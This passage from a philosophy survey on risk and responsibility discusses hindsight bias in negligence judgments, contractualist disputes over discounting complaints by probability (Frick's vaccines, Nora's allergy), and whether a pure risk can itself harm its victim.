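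One could reply that a rough figure is better than none. Adler's regulator also had to guess how far to trust each model of a chemical, and could not decline to decide. Burri accepts that we could press her reasoner for a best guess, but says it would not be the reasoner's considered judgment. She also allows that exact figures are sometimes unnecessary. Suppose, for example, that Lisa, an experienced handler, walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. These details all make an accident less likely than average, so if the average risk is acceptable, hers is too.

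In cases less clear than Lisa's, Burri thinks people should follow their society's rules of due care, such as leash laws, as long as good data about the whole population support them. They should depart from a rule only when their own circumstances defeat its purpose. For example, a retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory training course for new owners. An inexperienced man should not adopt an aggressive dog that could easily overpower him, even if he would keep it on a leash as the law requires.

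On this view, the reasonable person understands what sensible precautions are for and doesn't calculate probabilities, which seems closer to how careful people behave. Whose probability counts also matters less, because the only relevant figures are public ones about whole populations. But Burri offers the view only for activities that a society already regulates well. An unfamiliar activity may have no rules to follow and no data to base them on.

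### Judging the evidence after the event

Courts already know what happened when they apply the reasonable person standard. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can ignore that knowledge. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat could block the river under the bridge and flood the properties upstream. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage.

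One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial. They learned that the city had not hired one, that a flood had damaged a bakery during the bridge's first winter, and that the owner was suing. All of them used a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected damage. Here that meant

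$100,000 < P × $1,000,000,

so the operator was worth hiring if the annual probability of a flood, P, was above 10%. The judge at the trial told participants to use only the information available when the city made its decision. For some of them, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways that events could have turned out.

| What participants heard | Number of participants | Said the city should hire an operator, or was liable for not hiring one |
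|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 26 | 15 (58%) |
| Trial after the flood, with the warning | 25 | 14 (56%) |

A majority of the participants at the trial therefore condemned a decision that three quarters of those at the meeting had made, and the warning made almost no difference. Those at the trial also gave higher probabilities. The participants were students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion. An instruction on the burden of proof might have helped the city, but they received none. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that some may have decided who should win and then chosen a probability to match.

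The evidence also left plenty of room for disagreement. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, and a retired dock inspector said that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. If these events were unrelated, they would coincide in about 1% of years. But high water might loosen boats, and ice could block the bridge without any boat. Burri's ideal reasoner might have refused to give the single number the judge asked for.

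Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, report ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In half of the experiments, a strawberry farmer called Ms. Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money for flood barriers on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low. In the other, a downpour that "nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

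Participants rated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view" and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be none. Kneer and Skoczeń call the second measure subjective probability, but it concerns her evidence as well as her beliefs. Participants also judged whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is the test for negligence, and how much blame and punishment she deserved. The table gives the difference between the two versions' average ratings in standard deviations.

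| Judgment | No expert | An expert says the probability of a flood was 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Whether she had good reasons | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

Each column comes from a separate experiment in which 169 people saw one version each. Without the expert, people rated a flood as more likely if it had happened, even though the story said that nobody had foreseen it. The statistical analysis suggests that this led those who read about the deaths to think she had weaker reasons for her belief, and so to find her more negligent. With the expert's figure, the differences in probability and negligence were not statistically significant, although experiments of this size could miss a small effect. More than half of the participants still put the objective probability above the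 5% they had just read.

Among the other remedies, asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Showing them both endings and then saying which one had happened worked better, and the differences in probability and negligence were again no longer significant. Kneer and Skoczeń found much the same pattern in a second set of experiments, about a driver who speeds through a usually deserted crossroads.

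A court that adopts the expert's figure may reduce hindsight bias but rely on the wrong person's evidence. The standard depends on what a reasonable person in Ms. Russel's position would have known, and a hydrologist's 5% might rest on data that no farmer would have.

It is also not obvious that people who raise their estimates after a flood are making a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can be genuine evidence of how probable it was beforehand. Suppose a juror in the Duluth case is initially 80% confident that floods happen in 5% of years and 20% confident that they happen in 20% of years. The juror's overall probability of a flood is

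(0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.08.

A flood in the bridge's first winter is four times as likely on the higher rate, so the juror should now be equally confident in the two rates. The new estimate is

(0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.125.

The juror's estimate has risen from below the 10% threshold to above it without any error of reasoning. But 12.5% is an estimate of how often floods happen, based on everything the juror now knows. The city's evidence when it made its decision supported 8%, which is the figure that matters for negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski's questionnaire may have encouraged people to confuse the two figures, because it asked for the probability of a preventable flood "in any year".

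To show that the effect is a bias, Kneer and Skoczeń asked 84 people to judge both versions of the farmer's story side by side. About 80% gave the two farmers flood probabilities within five percentage points of each other. This suggests that people do not think the probability depends on the outcome. It does not show that someone who reads only one version is wrong to learn from its outcome, because a person who sees both outcomes has the same information about both farmers.

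According to Bigus and Georgiou's summary of the evidence, professional judges are less prone to hindsight bias than lay jurors but not immune to it. In the experiment reported in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who assessed negligence in a criminal case showed the bias.

Kneer (2022), in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, suggests that most people may not mean by "reasonable" what lawyers mean. In his story, Mr Garcia, who owns a shipping company, has his ships' safety systems checked every six months, the second-cheapest option. Kneer asked 148 people to rate how reasonable this was from 1 to 7, then to rate it again after learning what happened. Among those who learned that a ship had sunk and spilled its oil, the average rating fell from 5.43 to 4.09. Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of reasonableness depends partly on results, and that jurors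 who consider the outcome are therefore applying it correctly.

This experiment does not establish that conclusion. Each person saw only one outcome, and hindsight could have changed their second rating, just as it changed people's probability estimates in the farmer's story even when they had made estimates in advance. Kneer ran another experiment that stated the probability of harm, and concludes that hindsight bias does not explain the effect. If he is right, telling jurors to ignore hindsight will not be enough, and judges will have to explain that "reasonable" has a special meaning in court.

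Knowing that a risk turned out well should favour the person who imposed it, but in Kneer's experiment this effect was much smaller. Among people who learned that Garcia's ships had all stayed safe, the average rating rose only from 5.12 to 5.40.

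## Whose odds weaken a complaint when the facts already fix the victim (2012 to now)

Oberdiek used contractualism to decide how people should describe the risks they impose. Other contractualists ask directly whether someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits the risky act. In T. M. Scanlon's version of this test, we compare each person's complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. We may not add up small complaints to outweigh a large one. Scanlon imagines a worker in a television transmitter room who is suffering agonising electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. No viewer's complaint would be nearly as strong as his, so we must free him however many viewers would be annoyed.

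The strength of a complaint against a risk is harder to determine. If everyone who will die in an accident has a full complaint against dying, air travel and major building work look wrong, because both will kill somebody. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argued that contractualist principles would rule out all action if we extended them to everyday risks. The obvious remedy is to discount each person's complaint by their probability of suffering the loss. But James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, warned that contractualists who count only expected outcomes may end up recommending ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

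Discounting also requires a choice of probability. Suppose 1,000 people have an infection that will leave each of them permanently deaf in one ear. A medicine would prevent this, but exactly one of them has an allergy that makes the medicine fatal. The doctors know this, but no test can identify the allergic patient, who is in fact Nora. They must treat everyone or no one, and the patients are too ill to consent. Let a life in full health be worth 10 units, a life with one deaf ear 9.5, and death 0.

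| | Value with the medicine | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient, on the doctors' evidence | 9.99 | 9.5 |
| Nora, on the facts | 0 | 9.5 |
| Each of the other 999, on the facts | 10 | 9.5 |

Each patient has a 0.001 probability of dying on the doctors' evidence, so the medicine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each of them. It passes the test on this reading because it improves everyone's prospects, and nobody has a complaint against it. On the facts, Nora's probability of dying is 1 and everybody else's is 0. The medicine then fails the test because Nora has a complaint of 9.5 units against it, while each of the others has a complaint of only 0.5 against going without.

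How we interpret probability does not always matter this much. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that discounted complaints fit our intuitions in many public-health cases whichever interpretation we use.

### Frick's vaccines

Johann Frick gave the best-known defence of discounting in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's cases before criticising them. In these cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

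| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| 2 | Gives each child, independently, a 99.9% probability of full protection and a 0.1% probability of none | 1,000 |
| 3 | Fully protects 999,000 children but cannot work for 1,000 others, whom we can identify by their genes | 1,000 |

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. The 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help have undiscounted complaints against dying, while each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is only a thousandth as strong.

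Rüger's main argument starts with a single child. In his figures, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 units out of 10, and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, even if paralysis lowered the value of her life by just 0.02 units. The argument then adds children in the same position, one at a time, up to a million. Vaccine 2 remains the better choice for each child at every step, so it is hard to see when choosing it could become wrong. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that we did what was best for her when we had to choose.

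Someone who counts the complaints of those who eventually die must choose Vaccine 1 instead. The chance that Vaccine 2 works for every child is 0.999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^435, so at least one child will almost certainly die and have a full complaint.

Frick states that his probabilities depend on evidence, not on chance. He also considers a case like Nora's, in which a very expensive test could identify the children whom a vaccine will not help. He thinks we may skip the test because each child can expect us to spend only so much on learning more about her. If he is right, doctors who have no test at all may give Nora the medicine.

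Rüger finds this hard to accept. Suppose we have identified the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure destroys the list before anyone reads it. Frick would forbid the vaccine if we had the list but permit it if the list were lost, although the same children die either way. The computer failure seems a poor reason to think we can now justify the vaccine to them.

In Rüger's other case, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which has thinner glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the thin box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring their occupants and leaving them at 9.5 units each. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists will tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 when the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 when he shoots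 at the others. Frick's view then implies that you should let whoever is in the thin box die.

With only 20 hostages, the calculation would come out in favour of sparing the person in the thin box. Similarly, if Nora were one of 15 patients instead of 1,000, the medicine would be worth only 14/15 × 10 ≈ 9.33 to each, less than going without. Nora's loss and each other patient's gain would be the same in either group. Rüger concludes that Frick has let in the adding-up that contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick calls it counting the numbers without aggregating, since a larger group improves each person's own prospects. That answer works only if complaints depend on prospects as the decision-maker sees them, which his critics deny.

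### The complaint of someone already doomed

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, thinks a complaint like Nora's should keep its full strength. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, reports Otsuka's central case. To avert a disaster, a government must release a hazard over Florida, where one man would lose his leg, or over California, where 40 million people would each have a one in 40 million probability of dying. Exactly one Californian has a genetic predisposition that would make the hazard fatal. Otsuka would release it over Florida. In California, one actual person would suffer the whole of the death, whereas no football viewer suffers the combined annoyance of all the others, and the government's ignorance only prevents it from identifying that person.

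Otsuka gives the same verdict if a truly random roulette wheel will select the Californian who dies. Nobody is doomed beforehand in that version, so his objection to discounting complaints extends beyond people whose fates are already settled.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue from a principle of rationality. Two children will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. Another would leave one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the lucky one. The second medicine has the higher expected value for each child:

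(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.65) = 0.825.

If Teresa knew which child would do worse, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child that was, because she rightly gives extra weight to helping whoever is worse off. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it now. A guardian who accepted the gamble on a child's behalf would do so out of ignorance, and one of the two guardians would object if fully informed.

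Their cases are about whom to help, but the same reasoning applies to Nora's case. If the doctors knew who was allergic and still had to treat everyone or no one, contractualists would tell them to withhold the medicine. The answer would be the same whoever was allergic, so the doctors don't need to find out who it is.

This principle still avoids the problem of the miners. The rescuers might learn that they should block shaft A, or that they should block shaft B. Since no single answer holds whatever they learn, the principle allows them to block neither shaft.

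It also does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake or, strictly speaking, to Vaccine 2, because there is a minute probability that no child will die. This is awkward, since such a remote possibility should hardly affect what we may do. Steuwer makes a similar objection to theories that give special treatment to guaranteed deaths. If a coin toss decides which of two people is injured, the coin might land on its edge, so an injury is not strictly guaranteed.

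Defenders of Nora's complaint could also separate what makes the act wrong from what the doctors should decide. Perhaps giving the medicine is wrong because it will kill someone, and the doctors' certainty that it will is only the reason they should decide against it. Probability would then affect what the doctors should decide when they are unsure whether anyone is allergic, but it would not weaken an allergic person's complaint.

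### Doomed or merely unlucky

Steuwer takes a position between Frick's and Otsuka's. He discounts a complaint according to the chance of harm, not anyone's evidence about it. The facts fix which patient is allergic before the doctors act, and her chance of dying if they give the medicine is 1, so her complaint keeps its full strength. If the medicine instead killed through random mutations, and each patient had a 0.001 chance of a fatal one, Steuwer would discount every complaint and permit the medicine.

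Steuwer thinks the biological mechanism matters so much because we could tell the victim of a mutation that she had an excellent chance of surviving, but could not honestly tell Nora that. He supports this with a story from the Second World War, which its narrator, Anatol Rapoport, could not vouch for. Pilots at an air base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders rejected a plan that would have doubled the survival rate by sending half of them to die on one-way flights, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and sparing the rest.

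In Steuwer's variation, the commanders draw lots, then order all the pilots to take off without anyone knowing which planes are on one-way missions. On each pilot's evidence, the probability of death has fallen from 75% to 50%, yet the plan seems no less objectionable. If the draw was truly random, each pilot also had a 50% *chance* of death beforehand. Steuwer replies that the commanders must be able to justify each act separately, and by the time they order the flights, the draw has already doomed half the pilots.

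That reply creates a problem in the revolver case. Once the cylinder has stopped with the round out of line, the chance of a shot is 0. If only chance determines the strength of a complaint, the sleeper has no complaint against the shooter for pulling the trigger. To avoid this, Steuwer could discount the complaint using the probability given the shooter's evidence when nobody knows whether anyone is doomed. But then he would be open to an objection he makes to others.

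He points out that counting the complaints of eventual victims can make the verdict depend on who makes the decision. Suppose releasing a chemical would save every Californian from losing a little finger but give each of them an independent one in 40 million risk of death. The probability of at least one death is about 63% for the whole state but about 1% for Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. A complaint discounted to 1% might be weak enough to let each county release the chemical when the state government may not, although everyone faces the same risk either way.

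Now divide the 1,000 patients among 100 clinics, each deciding for ten people. Any given clinic has a 1% probability of treating the allergic patient. If it discounts her complaint accordingly, the result is

0.01 × 9.5 = 0.095,

which is less than the 0.5 that each patient without the allergy would lose by going untreated. Every clinic may then give the medicine, although a doctor deciding for all 1,000 may not. If the clinics refused to discount, they would have to withhold every medicine that might kill someone with an unknown allergy.

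Steuwer answers the worry about determinism as Glynn does, by relating chances to a level of description. He thinks the right level for moral decisions is that of people and their actions, because people cannot choose the exact force with which they toss a coin. But doctors cannot choose on the basis of an undetectable allergy either. If the description leaves out everything the doctors cannot act on, Nora's chance of dying goes back to 0.001, and she is no longer doomed.

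### The same person under two descriptions

Nora is the allergic patient, but on the doctors' evidence, the probability that Nora will die is 0.001 and the probability that the allergic patient will die is 1. These probabilities differ because the hypothesis h in P(h | e) changes, even though the evidence e is the same. So agreeing to use the doctors' evidence doesn't settle how strong her complaint is.

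Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, showed that this is a problem for the principle behind Frick's argument, that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects. Her later *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives a simple example. Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late, but Penelope does not know which patient has which surname. She has one dose of a medicine. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

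| How Penelope picks out the patients | Full dose to the first arrival | Half a dose each |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Belinda | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Ms Smith, Ms Jones | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If Penelope gives the full dose to whoever arrived first, both patients have better prospects when they are identified by first name, but one has much worse prospects when they are identified by surname. Her evidence is the same in both cases.

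Allowing ordinary names but excluding descriptions such as "the allergic patient" doesn't help because, as Mahtani points out, names are easy to invent. The doctors could decide to call the allergic patient "Frank", whoever that is, and Frank would be certain to die. Requiring labels that refer to the same person in every situation the doctors consider possible doesn't help either. Nora is the allergic patient in some of those situations but not in others, so the two labels can't both meet the requirement, and we can't tell from the words themselves which one does.

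Mahtani thinks that singling out one set of labels would be a moral choice, which the principle was supposed to avoid. Steuwer openly makes that choice, arguing that a victim's name has no bearing on what we owe her, whereas the description "the person with the genetic predisposition" conveys everything that matters about her situation. His argument is persuasive in Nora's case, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can determine the strength of her complaint from the evidence alone.

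Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle without choosing special labels. One is to prefer an option if it gives everyone better prospects under *at least one* set of labels, but this is almost the same as maximising total welfare. Suppose a policy gives six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units. We can use a die that has landed out of sight to define six labels, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. Each label then has an expected value of 12 ÷ 6 = 2, so any policy with a larger total would give everyone better prospects under these labels.

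Mahtani prefers the other way, which is to require better prospects under *every* set of labels that picks out each person exactly once. The medicine then fails, because one set includes "the allergic patient". But Vaccine 2 seems to fail as well. We could label the children by how well they will fare, breaking ties alphabetically, and the child ranked last is almost certain to die. Mahtani's stricter principle would therefore no longer support Frick's preference for Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) criticises this solution too. In *Names that contain multitudes* (2024), Mahtani makes a more modest recommendation, that policymakers consider how else they could pick out the people affected and whether doing so would change their decision.

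### Connected fates and compensation

Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, tries to repair Frick's approach. In his example, a vaccine would save the inhabitants of a town from losing a finger but would kill the ten who have a certain gene, and nobody knows who they are. He thinks Frick's reasoning fails here because it leaves out a conflict of interest between those ten and everyone else. He proposes accounting for how the inhabitants' outcomes depend on one another. Nora's case has the same structure, since if she is allergic, nobody else is. In Vaccine 2, however, whether one child dies is independent of whether another does.

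This repair keeps probabilities based on evidence, and it may not protect everyone who is already doomed. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients had an independent one in 1,000 probability of being allergic. The probability that at least one was allergic would be

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

Given the doctors' evidence, the patients' outcomes would be as independent of one another as those of the children who get Vaccine 2. But the patients' genes would already have fixed who, if anyone, would die. If the conflict of interest comes from dependence, an allergic patient in this group would have a weaker complaint than Nora, although the medicine would be just as certain to kill the patient.

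In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people eventually suffer, meaning the ways they are made worse off, and the risks they have to live under. Nora's death would then count in full. The other 999 patients might also have complaints about the risk, but only relative to somebody's evidence, since on the facts the medicine was never going to hurt them. The theory would therefore still have to specify whose evidence counts for them.

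Discounting also makes it hard to explain what the hospital owes Nora's family afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who discount complaints in advance cannot explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. The paper is about routine risks, but the difficulty also applies to the medicine. The doctors could adopt McCarthy's idea and promise in advance to compensate the family of anyone who dies. But on the doctors' evidence, the medicine was already better for every patient without that promise, so Frick's test gives them no reason to make it.

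## Whether either kind of risk can set back a victim's interests (2019 to now)

The 999 patients who would survive the medicine could complain about it more easily if the risk were itself a harm to them. Perry and Adler had argued that a mere frequency cannot harm anybody. But other writers argued that a risk could set back a person's interests even when no injury followed. Finkelstein pointed to an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, Oberdiek to one in having enough safe options, and Placani to one in dignity. In 2021 Rowe argued that all three were mistaken. Like them, he takes a harm to be a setback to a person's interests, and he considers only pure risks.

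Rowe's argument is a dilemma. A subjective risk, which for him includes a risk based on a reasonable person's evidence, exists only in somebody's mind and cannot affect the victim's interests. An objective risk exists outside anyone's mind, but there is no moment at which it damages the victim.

### A blank in the revolver

In the case Rowe uses against subjective risk, Beth wants to kill Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, unaware of her. She loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, aims at him and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that she has a one in six probability of killing him, but the round is a blank and would not have hurt Adam even if it had gone off.

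Rowe has no doubt that Beth acts wrongly, but he denies that her one-in-six credence does anything to Adam. That credence is a fact about her mind, and a credence can't by itself set back another person's interests. Rowe calls this the Interference Objection.

Oberdiek could reply that an interest in having safe options is not an interest in the state of one's body, so a risk can set it back without anything touching Adam, just as Oberdiek's hidden trap can do so without catching anybody. But the trap is there whatever anyone believes, whereas Beth's blank leaves the bench as safe as before. If Adam noticed the gun, he would no longer enjoy sitting there, but his fear would then cause the harm, and the risk would not be pure.

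In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) adds that appeals to lost options give odd results even when the danger is real. Babies and people with advanced dementia cannot plan their own lives, so a risk does not narrow their choices in the way Oberdiek describes. Yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is no less serious than playing it on an adult.

The Interference Objection is open to doubt as a general principle. Stefánsson remarks that Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth's loving him, even though her love would exist only in her mind. Lazar goes further, holding that people are better off simply because others are well disposed towards them. Bowen doubts this unless the people involved have a valuable relationship. But even if Beth's hatred sets back one of Adam's interests, she could hate him just as much without owning a gun. Anyone who thinks that subjective risks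 are harms has to find an interest that *probabilities* in other people's minds can set back.

### The lottery machine

In Rowe's other case, the danger exists outside Beth's mind. Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with 20 balls in it. The gun points at Adam, who again knows nothing about it, and will fire as soon as ball 13 comes out. If each ball is equally likely, the probability that Adam dies is one in 20. Rowe asks when the harm to Adam begins.

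The harm can only plausibly begin when Beth presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. It can't begin when she builds the device, because there is no danger until she turns it on. It also can't begin when a ball comes out, because that ball settles whether the gun fires. If it is ball 13, Adam dies and the risk was never pure, and if it is any other ball, no risk remains.

Against this answer, Rowe imagines a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work and can tell that ball 13 will not come out. The predictor tells a guardian of Adam's interests but does not tell Adam. Rowe thinks a rational guardian would now pay nothing to remove the risk. If the risk were a harm in itself, it would be rational to pay something.

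Some figures help to show what the guardian is paying for. Suppose the guardian would pay £2 million to save Adam from certain death, and values a risk at its expected cost. Without any prediction, the guardian would pay up to

(1/20 × £2,000,000) + (19/20 × £0) = £100,000

to stop the machine. The £2 million is what the guardian would pay on learning that ball 13 was coming, and the £0 is what the guardian would pay on learning that it was not. The possibility of death accounts for the whole £100,000, so the guardian is paying nothing to avoid the risk itself.

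Finkelstein could object that the example assumes what Rowe wants to prove. If being at risk is bad for Adam whatever happens, his guardian should pay a little extra even after hearing the good news. But it is hard to see what Adam would get for the money, since his afternoon on the bench would be the same whether the machine was running or switched off.

Rowe also answers the objection that the risk is bad because real people cannot predict the balls. Rowe argues that the risk would then depend on what people know, which makes it subjective again.

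Rowe assumes, as Glynn argued, that chances between 0 and 1 can exist in a deterministic world. The machine can then have a real one in 20 chance of killing Adam even though the predictor knows what will happen. If the balls moved truly randomly, nobody could predict the result with certainty from its causes, so the guardian could not get the good news in advance. But suppose ball 7 has already come out, and the guardian can pay to change the past so that the machine never ran. A guardian concerned only with Adam's interests would still seem to have no reason to pay, so Rowe's conclusion may not depend on determinism, even though his example does.

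Rowe also uses the revolver with the blank to answer Placani. Beth affronts Adam's dignity by acting as if she may gamble with his life. But she does this whether the round is blank or live, and with a blank the objective risk is zero. So if the affront sets back one of Adam's interests, the setback does not come from the objective risk.

### Stefánsson's ideal reasoner

Stefánsson replied in 2024. He measures risk in Bradley's way, by the credence of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible.

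In Stefánsson's main example, which involves no wrongdoer, a woman has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress, but she never comes under such stress and never learns of the condition. The facts about her heart determine what an ideal reasoner would believe, even if nobody believes it. Stefánsson compares this risk to the temperature on a very hot day, which can make it unsafe for her to go for a run whether or not she has looked at a thermometer. He argues that a risk of heart attack could likewise set back her interest in being safe.

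Using the same account, Stefánsson says that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that this raises the probability of ball 13 above zero. If a predictor can be certain that ball 13 will not come out, the ideal reasoner would be certain too, and the probability is zero. Adam then faces no risk, so the example can't show that risks are harmless. If the predictor is fallible, Adam may face a real risk, but Rowe has given no reason to think that his guardian would refuse to pay to remove it.

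This is a good answer to the example as Rowe tells it. It gives less support to the claim that the risk is a harm, because an uncertain guardian who cared only about whether Adam died would also pay £100,000. Finkelstein's example of airline passengers has the same problem, since people who want only to arrive alive will also pay for a safer plane.

Stefánsson also claims that a pure risk can be a harm whether or not determinism is true. But if the world is deterministic and the ideal reasoner can find out everything, Bradley's account gives only probabilities of 0 or 1, so there are no pure risks. If the probability of ball 13 is 0, Adam faces no risk, and if it is 1, the gun kills him.

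To avoid this result, Stefánsson needs to limit what the ideal reasoner can find out. The probability depends on where he sets the limit.

| What the ideal reasoner can find out | Probability of ball 13 when Beth presses the button, if another ball is going to come out |
|---|---|
| Everything, with unlimited accuracy | 0 |
| Whatever the best existing instruments can measure | possibly above or below 1/20, depending on what the instruments reveal |
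| How the machine works and how many balls it holds | 1/20 |

If the best possible judgment is limited by existing instruments, the comparison with temperature fails. Suppose a laboratory in another country builds a camera that can track the balls and predict every draw. The best possible judgment about Beth's machine would then be certain, so her machine would stop harming Adam, although nothing near the bench had changed. A better thermometer, by contrast, does not change the temperature. Perry had a similar objection to letting Ana's loss depend on the progress of genetics.

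Stefánsson could instead set the limit at what anyone could ever measure, whether or not somebody has built the instrument. That limit might be a feature of the world itself. If the laws of nature limit how accurately anyone can measure the balls, and tiny differences grow as the balls tumble, as they do in List and Pivato's number system, even an ideal reasoner might be unable to predict the draw. Pure risks could then exist in a deterministic world, but only if its laws made some facts impossible for any observer to discover, so Stefánsson's claim does not hold for determinism in general.

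Stefánsson suggests in a footnote that Frigg and Hoefer's kind of chance, which comes from the best summary of what happens in the world, would suit his purpose equally well. But such a chance can be one in 20 even if somebody knows which ball is coming. If he relied on such chances, he could no longer answer Rowe by saying that perfect prediction reduces the risk to zero, and would have to explain why a guardian who knew the outcome should still pay.

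In any case, his reply does not apply to many of the victims in this debate. When Beth fires her blank, the ideal reasoner knows what is in the revolver, so the probability that she kills Adam is zero. The same is true of a live round that has already stopped out of line with the barrel. Beth could have discovered either fact by opening the cylinder, so the probability would still be zero if the reasoner were modestly limited. If people wrong the victims in these cases, it is not because an objective risk of Stefánsson's kind harms them.

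### Counting the risk as well as the injury

Bowen explains why it would be useful if risks were harms. Many people think that the state should punish conduct only if it is harmful, that stronger rights protect us against greater harms, and that defensive force must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. If playing Russian roulette on someone harmed them even when the gun did not fire, all three ideas would apply to it without changes.

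Bowen still rejects the idea, partly because of cases in which the injury does happen. He counts people as harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% risk of an electric shock and another to a 25% risk of the same shock, and both receive it. They seem to have suffered equally, but if the risk is a harm in addition to the shock, the person who faced the higher risk has suffered more.

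Finkelstein answers that the injury, if it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen tests this by valuing the shock at 100 units of harm and each risk at its expected value.

| Total harm | 50% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk but no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Risk and shock, added together | 150 | 125 |
| Risk and shock, with the risk absorbed | 100 | 100 |
| Extra harm from the shock, if the risk is absorbed | 50 | 75 |

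Absorption makes the totals equal, but the same shock now adds 50 units of harm for one person and 75 for the other. Bowen also sees no principle to explain why the harm of being at risk should disappear just when the risked harm occurs.

A defender could mostly avoid this problem by assigning a much smaller harm to the risk. If the two risks counted as only 2 units and 1 unit of harm, the totals would be 102 and 101, and few people would be troubled by the difference. But such a small harm could hardly explain why Russian roulette is a serious crime or why the victim may use force to prevent it.

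The problem also arises for risks that nobody imposes. If lightning strikes two walkers and injures them equally, it would be strange to say that one suffered more because of standing in a more exposed place. Placani can avoid this example, since lightning does not insult anybody. Bowen objects that, on Placani's view, a risk of injury from a falling tree is then harmful only if a person is responsible for the risk, even though the tree would do the same damage either way.

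### Wanting not to be at risk

The most recent arguments that risk is a harm rely on people's desires. On a desire-based account of wellbeing, a person's life goes better when they get what they want and worse when they do not. Adam presumably does not want guns pointed at him, so Beth could make his life worse by frustrating that desire.

Bowen mainly objects that most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. He compares them to Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but Dan never goes, and the snow seems to have done him no good. If we count only things that people want for their own sake, the snow satisfied no desire that matters to Dan's wellbeing. Similarly, if Adam wants to avoid the risk only because he wants to stay alive, he loses nothing when the gun does not fire.

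To check whether anyone wants to avoid risk for its own sake, Bowen imagines a woman called Bloggs whose compensation for an injury would be so good that she does not mind whether it happens. The compensation also covers any anxiety and her general dislike of uncertainty. It would be odd if she still wanted not to be at risk. Even if a few people do have such a desire, Bowen doubts that it explains much, because playing Russian roulette on someone is serious even when the victim lacks that desire.

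Another question is how much people should know before their desires count. Someone who wants a slice of cherry pie may not know that they have developed an allergy, so many philosophers count only the desires people would have if they knew the facts. But a person who knew *all* the facts would know whether the pie was going to make them ill, and would no longer have a desire about the risk. Bowen replies on his opponents' behalf that if the allergy causes a reaction only half the time, a person can know everything about it before eating the pie without knowing whether they will react this time. He grants that this reply fails if determinism is true, since full knowledge beforehand would then reveal the outcome, and suggests counting the desires of someone who is *reasonably* well informed. So this theory, like Stefánsson's, needs a standard for how much an informed person knows.

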